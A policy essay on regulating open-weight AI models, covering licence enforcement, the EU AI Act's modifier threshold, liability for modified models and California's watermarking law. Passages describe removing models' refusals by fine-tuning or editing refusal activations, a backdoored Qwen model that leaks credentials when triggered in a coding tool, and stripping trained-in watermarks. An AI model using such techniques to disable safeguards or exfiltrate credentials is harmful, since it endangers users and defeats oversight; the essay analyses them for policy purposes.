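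Safeguard terms have a better chance of being enforced than terms that protect a developer's business. A ban on impersonating people concerns how someone uses the model and whom that harms, so a court could more easily treat it as separate from copyright than a ban on training competing models, which resembles the control over copying that Genius wanted. But Henderson and Lemley warn that even safeguard terms could fail if more courts adopt the reasoning of a federal judge in California, who in 2024 rejected the social network X's attempt to use its terms to stop a company from collecting public posts.

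### Who would sue, and for what?

Calder Labs, the developer, would normally have to sue for breach of the licence itself. A woman whose face appears in sexual images made in breach of the licence is not a party to it, so she would usually have no claim under it. Calder Labs has suffered much less harm than she has and would have to pay for the lawsuit.

Damages would be hard to prove because Calder Labs gave the model away and lost no sales. Copyright law allows fixed damages in some cases, but only for a protected work. A court could order the defendant to stop using Calder-1 and delete their copies, but it could not recall copies held by people outside the case.

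Developers have other reasons not to sue. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade automated collection, so a ruling that upheld online terms could be used against them. Henderson and Lemley also expect companies to enforce terms against competitors before they enforce terms that protect the public.

Laws against hacking are unlikely to fill the gap. The US Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer system does not commit a federal hacking offence just by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model already has access to the whole model.

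### What has enforcement achieved?

In late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms. Almost all open image models, such as Stable Diffusion, come with terms that would forbid making sexual images of people without their consent, yet Henderson and Lemley found no private lawsuits against the many people doing so. Companies had enforced their terms mainly by suspending accounts, which does not work on downloaded copies.

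Meta tried to control copies of the first Llama model, which it had released only to approved researchers. In 2023 it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial repositories. It eventually gave up, as copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

In May 2026 Meta sent a legal notice to Heretic, a project that develops free software for removing models' refusals. Heretic then deleted its altered versions of Llama from all the repositories it controlled, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. AI Productivity took such notices as a sign that Meta is willing to enforce its licence. But Heretic complied without a court ruling, and neither side has fully disclosed the legal claims, so the case does not establish that the licence is enforceable. The deletions also did not remove copies that other people had saved or stop them from altering Llama, which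 the Financial Times did in less than ten minutes.

A hosting platform can also act on a licence without going to court. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* found it unclear who had requested the removal. The incident suggests that a licence's limits on use can give a host a convenient reason to delete a model, but the same reason can be used to suppress satire.

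Public authorities have sued without relying on a licence. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney brought a case under California's unfair competition law against the operators of websites that used modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent.

### How conditions disappear along the way

Even an enforceable licence has to be passed on with the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared the licences of derivative models with those of the models they came from. The licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 such pairs, and tended to change from restrictive or commercial terms to more open ones. Google's licence for Gemma required anyone who passed on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but when derivatives changed licence, they most often changed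 to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

Licence terms are lost more often when people build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched GitHub projects for 9,112 popular models and checked that each project's code loaded the model. They classified 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a project as licence violations. About 85% of the violations involved a project with a permissive licence using a model with a machine-learning licence, the category for AI-specific terms such as use limits. Only 0.4% of projects using such models kept that type of licence.

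The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the licences are interpreted. A set of EU compatibility rules that largely overlooks AI-specific terms flagged only 3.2% of links. A project's MIT licence may also cover only its own code, and a project that fetches the model from Hugging Face each time it runs may not be distributing the weights. The share of real breaches could be well below 35.5%, but anyone who relies on a project's permissive label still won't learn which uses the model's licence bans.

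Developers often drop even licence conditions that only require copying a text file, so they are unlikely to preserve a page of banned uses. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,077 models labelled with permissive licences that led to working applications. Of these, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Where a model had both, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice.

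Much of this is probably carelessness, which software can partly correct. A prototype built for the 2025 study found a compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. Hugging Face could also automatically copy the original terms to any derivative whose uploader names the base model. Neither measure would help if the uploader hides where the model came from.

### What can a statute repair?

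A legislature can require developers to put a safeguard term in their licences. California's AI Transparency Act does this for latent disclosures, the machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and sets a deadline for revoking the licence of anyone who disables them. A legislature can also ban the harmful conduct itself, whether or not the person agreed to a licence, as the UK does by making it an offence to possess a tool made to create child sexual abuse images.

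| Weak point of a private licence | If a statute requires the term | If a statute bans the conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Weights may have no copyright | Not repaired; the term still depends on a contract | Repaired |
| The downloader never agreed | Partly repaired if official downloads must require acceptance; not for other copies | Repaired |
| The term disappears from derivatives | Not repaired once someone removes it | Repaired in law, though users may not know the rule |
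| Only the developer can sue | Repaired only if the statute lets a regulator or victim sue the user | Repaired for regulators; victims need a right to sue |
| Damages are hard to prove | Repaired only if the statute sets a penalty | Repaired by fines or other penalties |
| Copies cannot be recalled | Not repaired | Not repaired |
| The user is anonymous or abroad | Not repaired | Mostly not repaired |

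Requiring a licence term therefore achieves little unless the statute also penalises users who break it. Without that penalty, a regulator can punish Calder Labs for leaving the term out, but only Calder Labs can act against a user who ignores it. In 2024 the NTIA also mentioned letting an agency review licences before a developer releases weights. Such a review could improve the wording but would not bind anyone who later receives a copy of the weights without the licence.

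Henderson and Lemley favour statutes over private licence terms as a way to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Private terms can chill research and restrict competition, and no legislature has approved them. But a private company can refuse to license its model for hate speech and disinformation even where the First Amendment limits what American lawmakers can do about them. A statute that ordered every developer to include the same ban could lose this advantage of licences, because the restriction would then come from the government.

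### Pellworth and the anonymous downloader

A licence works best on a company like Pellworth, which accepted the terms under its own name, has assets and sells a product that depends on Calder-1. If Calder Labs ended the licence, Pellworth's customers might ask whether they could still lawfully use the software. Even a doubtful legal claim could persuade Pellworth to comply, because replacing a filter costs less than fighting a lawsuit or rebuilding the product on another model.

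A signed agreement would be stronger still, especially if it included a promise to pay, because courts are less likely to let copyright law override such a contract. Moonshot already requires signed agreements from larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3. Calder Labs could use them to require API providers to run filters, report serious misuse and submit to audits. It could then sue a provider for breaking a specific promise, without having to show that the public licence is enforceable against everyone. But a developer acting alone could not demand much, because providers could offer Qwen or gpt-oss instead if these duties cost too much.

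An anonymous user might download an altered copy of Calder-1 that someone has renamed and labelled as MIT-licensed. This user has not agreed to Calder Labs' licence, owes the company no money and has no product to lose. If they use the model for fraud, the police may trace them through the victims or the payments, and prosecutors can charge them without relying on the licence.

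## Who should answer for a modified model?

A statute can bind Pellworth even where Calder Labs' licence cannot, but lawmakers have to decide what Pellworth should answer for. Suppose its fine-tuning weakened some of Calder-1's refusals, and a customer uses the drafting software to write fake court orders demanding payment. The customer committed the fraud, but Calder Labs built the model and Pellworth modified it and sold access to it, so each company can tell a victim that the other should have prevented the fraud.

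*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how lawmakers could divide responsibility for a modified model. In the paper, a "downstream developer" is anyone who changes another organisation's model, which covers both Pellworth and a hobbyist who publishes a copy without refusals. Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly or require the original developer to prepare for what they might do. Lawmakers could also rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance without passing new rules.

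Regulating modifiers directly lets an authority act against whoever made the dangerous change. The authority could require modifiers to register, update the model card, test the new version, repair its safeguards and report incidents. This is difficult to enforce because so many people modify models. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Small companies would find compliance expensive, and some would ignore the rules if they thought nobody would check. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to notice what the changes have damaged, although someone who holds the weights can investigate more than a customer who fine-tunes through an API.

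Original developers are fewer and richer than modifiers, but Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they suggest for developers, such as vetting customers and capping how much customers can fine-tune, would be impractical for open models. Calder Labs could still test likely modifications before release, leave a safety margin for them, and tell modifiers which changes it considers dangerous.

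Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and with duties on original developers, then regulate some modifiers if harm from modified models accumulates. But they found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, possibly because it is so difficult to prove that a modification caused it. A regulator who waits for proven cases could therefore wait a long time, even if the harm is common.

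### The EU's one-third test

The EU already regulates some modifiers directly. The AI Act places its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider", and guidelines from the European Commission (2025) treat the organisation that develops and uploads a model as its provider, rather than the site that stores it. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the modifier must have used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

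That threshold is very high. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter per token. A modifier who retrains the whole network trains as many parameters as the developer did, so they cross the threshold only if they use more than a third as many tokens. Calder Labs trained the small Calder-1 on 15 trillion tokens, so the threshold for that model is 5 trillion tokens, or 6 × 10²³ operations.

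If Pellworth fine-tunes the model on 500 million tokens of contracts, it uses 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-thousandth of that amount. Removing the refusals by training on 10 million tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which falls short by a factor of 500,000. Training on the 300 million tokens of biology texts that O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models would fall short by a factor of more than 16,000. Many makers of "abliterated" copies hardly train the model at all. They find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and edit the weights to suppress it.

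Modifiers often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. If they can't reasonably estimate it, fixed thresholds apply, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains. These are a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. For the small Calder-1, the fixed threshold is 18 times lower than the one based on its actual training computation, so Calder Labs could make the rule stricter for modifiers by keeping that figure secret. Even so, removing the model's refusals would take nearly 28,000 times less computation than the fixed threshold.

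Most modifiers who reach the threshold have to document only their own changes and the data they added, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. But if the model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the safety duties and must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

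A computation test exempts small businesses, and a company that can afford a third of a large training run can probably afford a compliance team. But computation is a poor measure of danger. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve finished models, such as fine-tuning and giving them tools. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and removing a safeguard costs even less.

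The Commission has some room to depart from the one-third threshold, which is only indicative. The guidelines are not legally binding, and each case needs its own assessment. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals from the large Calder-1 significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computation it took. But the same guidelines do not let a developer escape the systemic-risk category by adding safeguards, and a modifier could argue that removing them doesn't change a model's category either. It would be clearer to revise the guidelines so that deliberately disabling safeguards counts as a significant change.

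Under the guidelines, fine-tuning by the original developer or on its behalf never creates a new model, however large the change, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains. This limits a tactic that worries Williams and colleagues, in which a developer has a separate subsidiary do the fine-tuning that the developer's own duties forbid.

The other part concerns developers who exclude the EU when they release a model. If Calder Labs clearly did so with Calder-1, and Pellworth then sold a product built on the model there, the European Commission would treat Pellworth as the provider of Calder-1 itself, even if Pellworth had done no fine-tuning. Pellworth would then have to answer for training that it had no part in.

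### A test based on safeguards

Williams and colleagues sketch a trigger that depends much less on computation. It applies only if the original model is already regulated. A modifier would then have duties if they intentionally or knowingly altered its safeguards significantly, or if they had other reasons to think the change created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the developer or a big improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields. They would have to register, describe the change and its purpose, and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that they have reduced it. Lawmakers could exempt models that the original developer has shown to be safe even without safeguards.

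If the large Calder-1 were covered, this test would apply to anyone who published a copy without refusals, even if making it took ten minutes. It works less well when a company weakens refusals by accident. Pellworth did not intend to weaken them, and if it never checked, it did not know that it had. The word "knowingly" could therefore reward a company for not checking. A simple fix would be to require anyone who sells a modified model to run a standard set of harmful requests through both the original and the modified version, and keep the results.

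Anonymous uploaders are unlikely to register their modified models, so hosting platforms would have to enforce the duty. They could ask for proof of registration before publishing a model advertised as no longer refusing requests.

### How a rule for one company can make another do less

Rules for modifiers can also change what the original developer does. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game between two companies, a "generalist" that makes a general-purpose model and a "specialist" that adapts it for a particular market.

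A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for the generalist company, the specialist company or both. The generalist then decides how much safety to build in. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add. They share the revenue in a proportion fixed beforehand, and if either pulls out, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Let g be the level that the generalist builds in and s the final level, so that the specialist adds s − g. Suppose customers pay more for a safer product, so that revenue equals s, and the companies split it evenly. Each company's cost is the square of what it contributes, which makes each further improvement more expensive than the last:

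- Generalist's profit = s/2 − g²
- Specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − g)²

Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, because any further safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 0.49, which is below the product's current level. The generalist can now build in no safety, because the specialist will meet the whole requirement itself and still make a tiny profit of about 0.005. The generalist then earns 0.245 with no costs, up from 0.1875, and final safety falls to 0.49.

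Under the same formulas, a weaker rule can reduce safety further. With a minimum of 0.38, the generalist still earns slightly more by contributing nothing than it did before, and final safety drops to 0.38. Below 0.375, the effect disappears because the generalist prefers to keep contributing.

| Rule | Generalist builds in | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
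|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50 and specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone raises safety to 1.00, but it leaves the specialist with no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market. Binding both companies reaches the same safety level and makes both better off than without regulation. Each would have liked to promise more safety from the start if the other did the same, but neither could trust the other to keep the promise until regulation made it binding.

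The result doesn't depend on the even split. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the game, at least one weak rule for the specialist backfires whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. They found the same effect in a game where the companies invest in performance as well as safety, whenever each company would invest in both without regulation.

### What changes when the weights are open

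Calder Labs gives its model away and may receive nothing from Pellworth. In the game, a generalist with no share of the revenue never builds in any safety, with or without a rule for the specialist, so the rule can't backfire by reducing the generalist's effort. Real open-weight developers spend money on safety to protect their reputations, sell their own API services or obey the law, but the game leaves out those motives. The game fits Kimi K3 better, at least for the larger sellers that need a separate agreement with Moonshot, if those agreements include payment.

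The game also allows the specialist only to add safety, whereas anyone with the weights can remove it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can degrade safety, especially when weights are open, and leave the problem for later work. Revenue also does not always rise with safety, since people download an altered Calder-1 because its refusals are gone.

Contrary to another assumption, one company's work can't always replace the other's. Pellworth can add a filter for legal work, but it can't remove dangerous biology texts from the training data after Calder Labs has trained the model. Calder Labs doesn't lose everything if Pellworth gives up, because thousands of other people can still use the model.

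The basic worry still applies despite these differences. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares AI companies with food suppliers that relax their own checks because the law makes every restaurant inspect its ingredients. If Calder Labs skipped data filtering because the law made API providers and companies like Pellworth screen requests, the customers of those businesses might be no worse off. But people who run Calder-1's open weights at home, like diners who buy straight from the supplier, would lose one of the few safeguards they have. A rule for commercial users is therefore safer alongside a duty on the developer, even if the rule doesn't reduce safety on average.

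Laufer stresses that the model doesn't measure any existing law. It cannot show whether rules for their customers have led developers to cut safety work. A regulator would have to check the developers' budgets and test results to find out.

### What Microsoft and Nvidia advise

In October 2026, Microsoft and Nvidia published joint guidance for businesses that run open-weight models themselves and may have to supply the controls a provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

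The guidance advises businesses to check where a model file came from before testing its behaviour. A cryptographic signature can confirm that the file is the one its publisher released. If there is no signature, the business should record the file's integrity as an open risk. Behavioural tests cannot replace this check because they can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The security company ProjectDiscovery put one into a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using a public dataset and a rented chip. When the trigger appeared while the model was running inside a coding tool, the model disclosed the project's credentials.

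The companies also warn that, like fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections without hurting its ordinary performance, so a business that checks only product quality may miss the damage. Because retraining a model is slow, they recommend controls that a business can update quickly, such as filters on requests and answers, limits on access and speed, and human oversight. They also advise businesses to watch for new variants of the model, changes to the repository it came from and newly reported flaws.

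This advice is sensible, though it suits the two companies that published it. Both release open-weight models and sell products for running them, and the guidance leaves much of the work to their customers.

The file check would be the easiest part to turn into law. An inspector could ask Pellworth for its record and compare the file with the original. The law would also have to require developers to sign their releases, which costs little. A signature shows only who published a file and that nobody has changed it since, and someone who alters a model can sign the altered copy too.

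Compliance with a duty to test again after each modification would also be easy to check, and the duty would close the gap that the word "knowingly" leaves. A duty to use filters makes sense for products open to the public, but less so for a hospital whose own staff use Calder-1 to summarise patients' notes, where limits on access matter more. The advice on monitoring and human oversight is too general to enforce with fines, since it doesn't specify how often a business should look for new flaws or what the human overseer must do. It could still help a court decide whether a business had been careful. Williams and colleagues expect government guidance to have that effect, and industry guidance may too.

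### Suing afterwards or setting duties beforehand

Under negligence law, a victim has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. This covers dangers that no legislature foresaw, and it costs a careful company little. A prior duty, such as a required test, applies before anyone is hurt and needs no victim to prove anything, but harmless businesses have to pay for it as well. (The EU's product liability law lets victims claim for defective products without proving fault, though it excludes some open-source software.)

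| Possible defendant | Can a victim find them? | Can they pay? | Can a victim show that they caused the harm? | Would a prior duty reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calder Labs | Yes, though perhaps abroad | Usually, unless the harm is enormous | Difficult once others have changed the model | Yes, before release |
| Pellworth | Yes | For ordinary losses | Often, if it keeps logs and test results | Yes |
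| API provider | Yes | Usually | Only if it kept the relevant records | Yes |
| Publisher of an altered copy | Seldom | Rarely | Difficult, because many similar copies exist | Mostly through hosting platforms |
| Person misusing a copy at home | Only if an investigation leads to them | Rarely | Often, once identified | Hardly |

Causation is usually the hardest thing to prove. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers can disable watermarks and run a model where nobody keeps records, so investigators struggle to connect an attack with a particular model. Even if they succeed, the developer can argue that another model would have given the same help.

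The fake court orders are an easier case. If Pellworth keeps logs, they will record what the customer asked for and what the software wrote. Pellworth and Calder Labs may still blame each other for the failure to refuse, but test results from before and after fine-tuning would help greatly to settle that. If the original model refused such requests and Pellworth's version did not, Pellworth's change probably caused the failure. A prior duty to test would therefore provide evidence that a lawsuit needs. Williams and colleagues mention that lawmakers could create a presumption of responsibility. It would be reasonable to apply one to a company that failed to keep its test results.

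Reasonable care is harder to define for Calder Labs. De Gregorio argues that broad standards of this kind, like the one proposed in California's SB 1047, burden open-weight developers disproportionately because they can't see or control later use. This objection is strong if a court holds Calder Labs responsible for every crime committed with a modified copy, but much weaker if the court considers only the choices it made while it still had control. A statute could limit the developer's liability to failures before release, such as not testing the model with its refusals removed or ignoring the results of that test.

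How well lawsuits work also depends on the size of the harm. Pellworth or its insurer could probably compensate the victims of one fraud, and the prospect of paying gives Pellworth a reason to be careful. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and lawsuits, like fines, do little to deter a start-up close to bankruptcy. Lawsuits are therefore suited to fairly common harms with identifiable victims, while rare catastrophes require duties that apply before any harm occurs.

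The EU's new ban on nudification systems covers both systems made for that purpose and systems put on the market without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). "Reasonable" is a term from negligence law, but a regulator can enforce the ban before there is a victim. The ban also has no computation threshold, so a company that fine-tunes an open image model for a few minutes and sells the result as an undressing app is responsible for it, even though the company used far too little computation to count as the provider of a new model.

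## How does California's AI labelling law divide duties?

California's AI Transparency Act gives developers, licensees and hosting platforms separate duties concerning the same model. It is meant to help people find out whether a picture, video or recording came from an AI system. Like the EU's ban on nudification systems, it applies regardless of how much computation was used to train a model. The Act doesn't require marks on text, so almost none of its duties apply to a language model like Calder-1, but it covers the image models that hobbyists share on Hugging Face and Civitai.

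### Three laws in two years

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) originally applied to anyone who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers had to put a latent disclosure, or hidden mark, in every image, video or recording their systems created. The mark had to contain the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, and had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as was technically feasible. Providers also had to offer users a visible label and a free tool for detecting the provider's marks.

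Under SB 942, a provider that licensed its system had to require the licensee by contract to keep the system's ability to add the mark. If the provider knew that a licensee had disabled this ability, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start of these duties from January to 2 August 2026 and added a duty for hosts. From 1 January 2027, a site that lets Californians download a system's code or weights "shall not knowingly make available a GenAI system that does not place disclosures" under the Act. This rule applies to sites of any size, so it covers a university's download page as well as Hugging Face. From the same date, social networks and search engines with more than two million monthly users must show people the marks they find.

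SB 1000 then rewrote the rules for providers and licensees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises that day's new laws. SB 1000 took effect immediately, according to *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (National Law Review, 2026). The original version had been in operation for less than two months.

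### What SB 1000 changed

The enacted text, as reproduced in CalMatters' bill database (2026), removes the million-user threshold. Anyone who produces a generative system that the public can access in California is now a covered provider. According to an April analysis for a Senate committee, the aim was to make people who download and modify open-source systems responsible for marking too. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that marking costs little compared with developing a model. That is true for a company that trains a model from scratch, but much less so for someone who adapts an existing one in a few hours.

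SB 1000 also dropped the visible label because people can easily fake one. A provider must still offer users a free tool that checks for its marks, but it can now direct them to one made by someone else.

The biggest change for licensees is that providers no longer have to revoke anything. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new process, which works as follows:

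1. When a provider licenses its system, it tells the licensee what the Act requires of them.
2. If the provider knows that an "identifiable" licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours either to end the licensee's permission or to notify them of the breach.
3. A licensee who receives this notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and sharing it, including any copies, and to report back.
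4. If the licensee doesn't report back, or admits to having done neither, the provider reports them to the state's attorney general.

A provider that chooses to send a notice can therefore get an answer within a week of discovering the change, if the notice arrives promptly. The Act sets no deadline for the final report to the attorney general. It also states that providers do not have to monitor or investigate what licensees do. The June draft still required termination, so descriptions of the bill from that summer are out of date on this point.

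| Actor | 2 August to 29 September 2026 | Since 30 September 2026 | Penalty now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Marks images, video and audio if its system has over a million monthly users | Marks them whatever the number of users, as far as technically feasible | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation |
| Licensee who disables marking | Must stop once the developer revokes the licence | Must repair the system or stop within 96 hours of a notice | $5,000 per violation |
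| Hosting platform | No duty | No duty until 1 January 2027, then a ban on knowingly offering unmarked systems | $5,000 per violation |

The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue for these penalties. Each day of a developer's breach counts separately, so a single breach that lasts 30 days could cost $150,000. The clause that sets this daily count does not mention hosts or licensees, although a licensee who publishes a modified system can also become a covered provider.

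### A hobbyist's image model

Suppose a hobbyist in Lisbon fine-tunes an open image model on photographs of painted tiles. She names the complete model Azulejo and publishes it on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, the same permissive licence as the original model. About 4,000 people download it each month, some of them in California.

Before 30 September, she had no duties under the Act because Azulejo had far fewer than a million users. Hugging Face had no duties yet either. The developer of the original model may have been above the million-user threshold, but it would have had trouble counting the people who ran copies on their own machines.

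Since that date, the hobbyist has been a covered provider, even though she lives in Portugal. She must make Azulejo mark its images as far as technically feasible, give people a way to check the marks, and tell licensees about their duties. She can tell licensees in a paragraph next to the licence on the model's page. But Jewitt and colleagues found that people who reuse models often drop even the licence text, so many downstream users will never see that paragraph.

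The checking tool requirement is harder to meet for a developer who releases only weights. The developer can use someone else's tool, but the Act requires it to be accessible through the system's "user interface", and a file of weights has no interface. A link on the model's page is probably the closest the developer can get, and it is unclear under the Act whether that is enough.

A developer who published only a LoRA might have no duties under the Act. The Act defines a generative AI system as an AI that can generate synthetic content, which a LoRA can't do without a base model. A prosecutor could reply that the developer built the LoRA to be used with one. Whether the Act covers most of what hobbyists share on Civitai depends on which reading is right.

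The hobbyist is also a licensee of the original developer. If the developer's model came with a built-in mark and her fine-tuning destroyed that mark, the developer could write to her account once it found out. She would then have 96 hours to repair Azulejo or take it down. But the developer has no duty to search for models like hers.

### Revoking a licence from a stranger

Suppose someone downloads Azulejo, turns off the marking and uploads the altered model under a throwaway name. Under the original Act, a developer above the threshold who discovered such a copy had 96 hours to revoke the licence, but might have had nobody to send the revocation to. Apache 2.0 also describes its copyright licence as perpetual and irrevocable.

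In June 2026, GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs asked the legislature to remove this conflict. They argued that programmers can safely build on each other's work only because open-source permissions don't expire. They also said revocation was unnecessary because the law already covers anyone who modifies a system and offers it to the public. TechNet, a technology industry group, made a related complaint about developers having to police their customers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

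Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software non-profit, disagreed with the objection in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature* (2026). He points out that permissive licences let people who pass on software add their own terms, so a company could publish a model under the MIT licence with an extra term that satisfied the Act. Licences such as the GPL, which require people to share modified versions on the same terms, already end when someone breaches them. Kühn adds that GitHub named no model whose distribution the law would block.

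Adding a licence term works for a developer's next release but not for earlier ones, because a new term cannot bind people who already hold a copy under the old licence. It also turns a standard licence into a custom one, which other developers then have to read and check. Black Forest Labs, for example, has published the image model FLUX.1 schnell under a standard licence, Apache 2.0.

The version Newsom signed mostly avoids the dispute. A developer can send a notice instead of ending the licence, and the statute itself requires the licensee to repair the system or stop using it. That duty therefore applies even if Apache 2.0 still permits the licensee to use the model.

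The Act does not help anyone find an unknown licensee, and a developer that can't identify the licensee has no duty to do anything. The Act doesn't define "identifiable", but a licensee whose account can receive messages might qualify, because the developer could send the notice there.

The law is even harder to apply to someone who turns off the marking at home and shares only the pictures. That person is not a covered provider, because the public cannot access their system, and the notice process applies only if the developer learns who they are. The Governor of California's list of other laws signed that day includes a ban on deleting digital watermarks, and that ban may cover some people who remove marks from finished pictures.

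### What must a host know?

The ban on hosts is another way to deal with the stranger's copy, because Hugging Face can delete it without knowing who uploaded it. From 1 January, however, the host breaks the law only if it offers the model "knowingly", and the Act doesn't define that word either. California's Penal Code uses it to mean knowing the relevant facts, even if the person doesn't know they amount to an offence. A court could read this civil law the same way. Hugging Face would then be liable if it kept offering a model it knew produced unmarked images, but not merely for never having tested the file.

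A detailed complaint with sample images and instructions for reproducing them would probably give a host this knowledge, as would the host's own test. A model card that doesn't mention marking is weak evidence, since the model may still add marks. The title "no watermark" is stronger evidence, but only if somebody at the host has seen it.

This gives hosts a reason not to ask uploaders how their models mark images. If Hugging Face required every uploader to declare this, and one said their model doesn't mark images, Hugging Face could be in breach until it removed that model. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which limits this tactic, but a host that waits for complaints is fairly safe. It might also argue that Section 230 overrides the ban.

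SB 1000 greatly increased the number of models the ban could cover, without changing the ban's wording. With the million-user threshold, the most natural reading was that the ban covered only models from a few very popular providers. Without it, almost every image model on Hugging Face could be covered, including many that their makers uploaded years ago and no longer maintain. If a court counted one violation per model, knowingly offering 1,000 of them would cost a host $5 million.

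The process for licensees could help hosts, but the Act doesn't require anyone to notify the platform distributing the copy. The developer only has to notify the licensee and sometimes the attorney general. If the developer sent the same notice to Hugging Face, the platform would have the knowledge that the ban requires. Making this step compulsory would take almost no extra effort and would work even when the uploader never replied.

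### Marks from a separate program and marks in the weights

Whether Azulejo "places disclosures" can depend on which program someone uses to run it. Most marks come from a separate program, which may attach a signed record to the finished image file or hide a pattern in its pixels. The original code for Stable Diffusion included a step that hid a pattern, and users could turn it off by disabling a single line. Other people skipped the step without choosing to, because they loaded the weights in a program that didn't have it.

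A watermark trained into a model's weights works in any program that runs the model. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez and colleagues retrained an image model's decoder, the part that turns its internal representation into pixels. Every image the model produced then contained the same hidden 48-bit number, which a second program could read. There are about 280 trillion such numbers, enough to give every model its own.

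The watermark reader can detect a mark without matching all 48 bits. If the bits in an unmarked image behave like coin tosses, about 24 will match by chance. Requiring at least 41 matches would wrongly flag about three unmarked images in ten million. Fernandez and colleagues could still identify more than 90% of marked images after cropping away nine-tenths of each image.

But anyone who has the weights can retrain the decoder again. Hu and colleagues did so in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) and removed the mark while preserving image quality. A user can often replace the marked decoder with a compatible unmarked one, which takes even less work. Language models have a similar weakness. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), Gu and colleagues trained models to write watermarked text, but the models stopped doing so after further training on unwatermarked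 text.

A built-in mark is therefore more likely to survive careless handling than a deliberate attempt to remove it. Hobbyists who fine-tune an image model usually leave its decoder alone, so a mark in the original model would probably survive in Azulejo with no effort from the hobbyist. A host could also check for the mark by generating a few images with any program, although someone who wanted unmarked images for a fraud could still get them.

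Built-in marks also can't hold all the information that California requires. Because every image contains the same number, the mark can identify Azulejo but can't show when someone made the image. A separate program has to add the time, and the user can leave that program out. The hobbyist's best course is probably to keep the built-in mark and supply a program that adds the rest.

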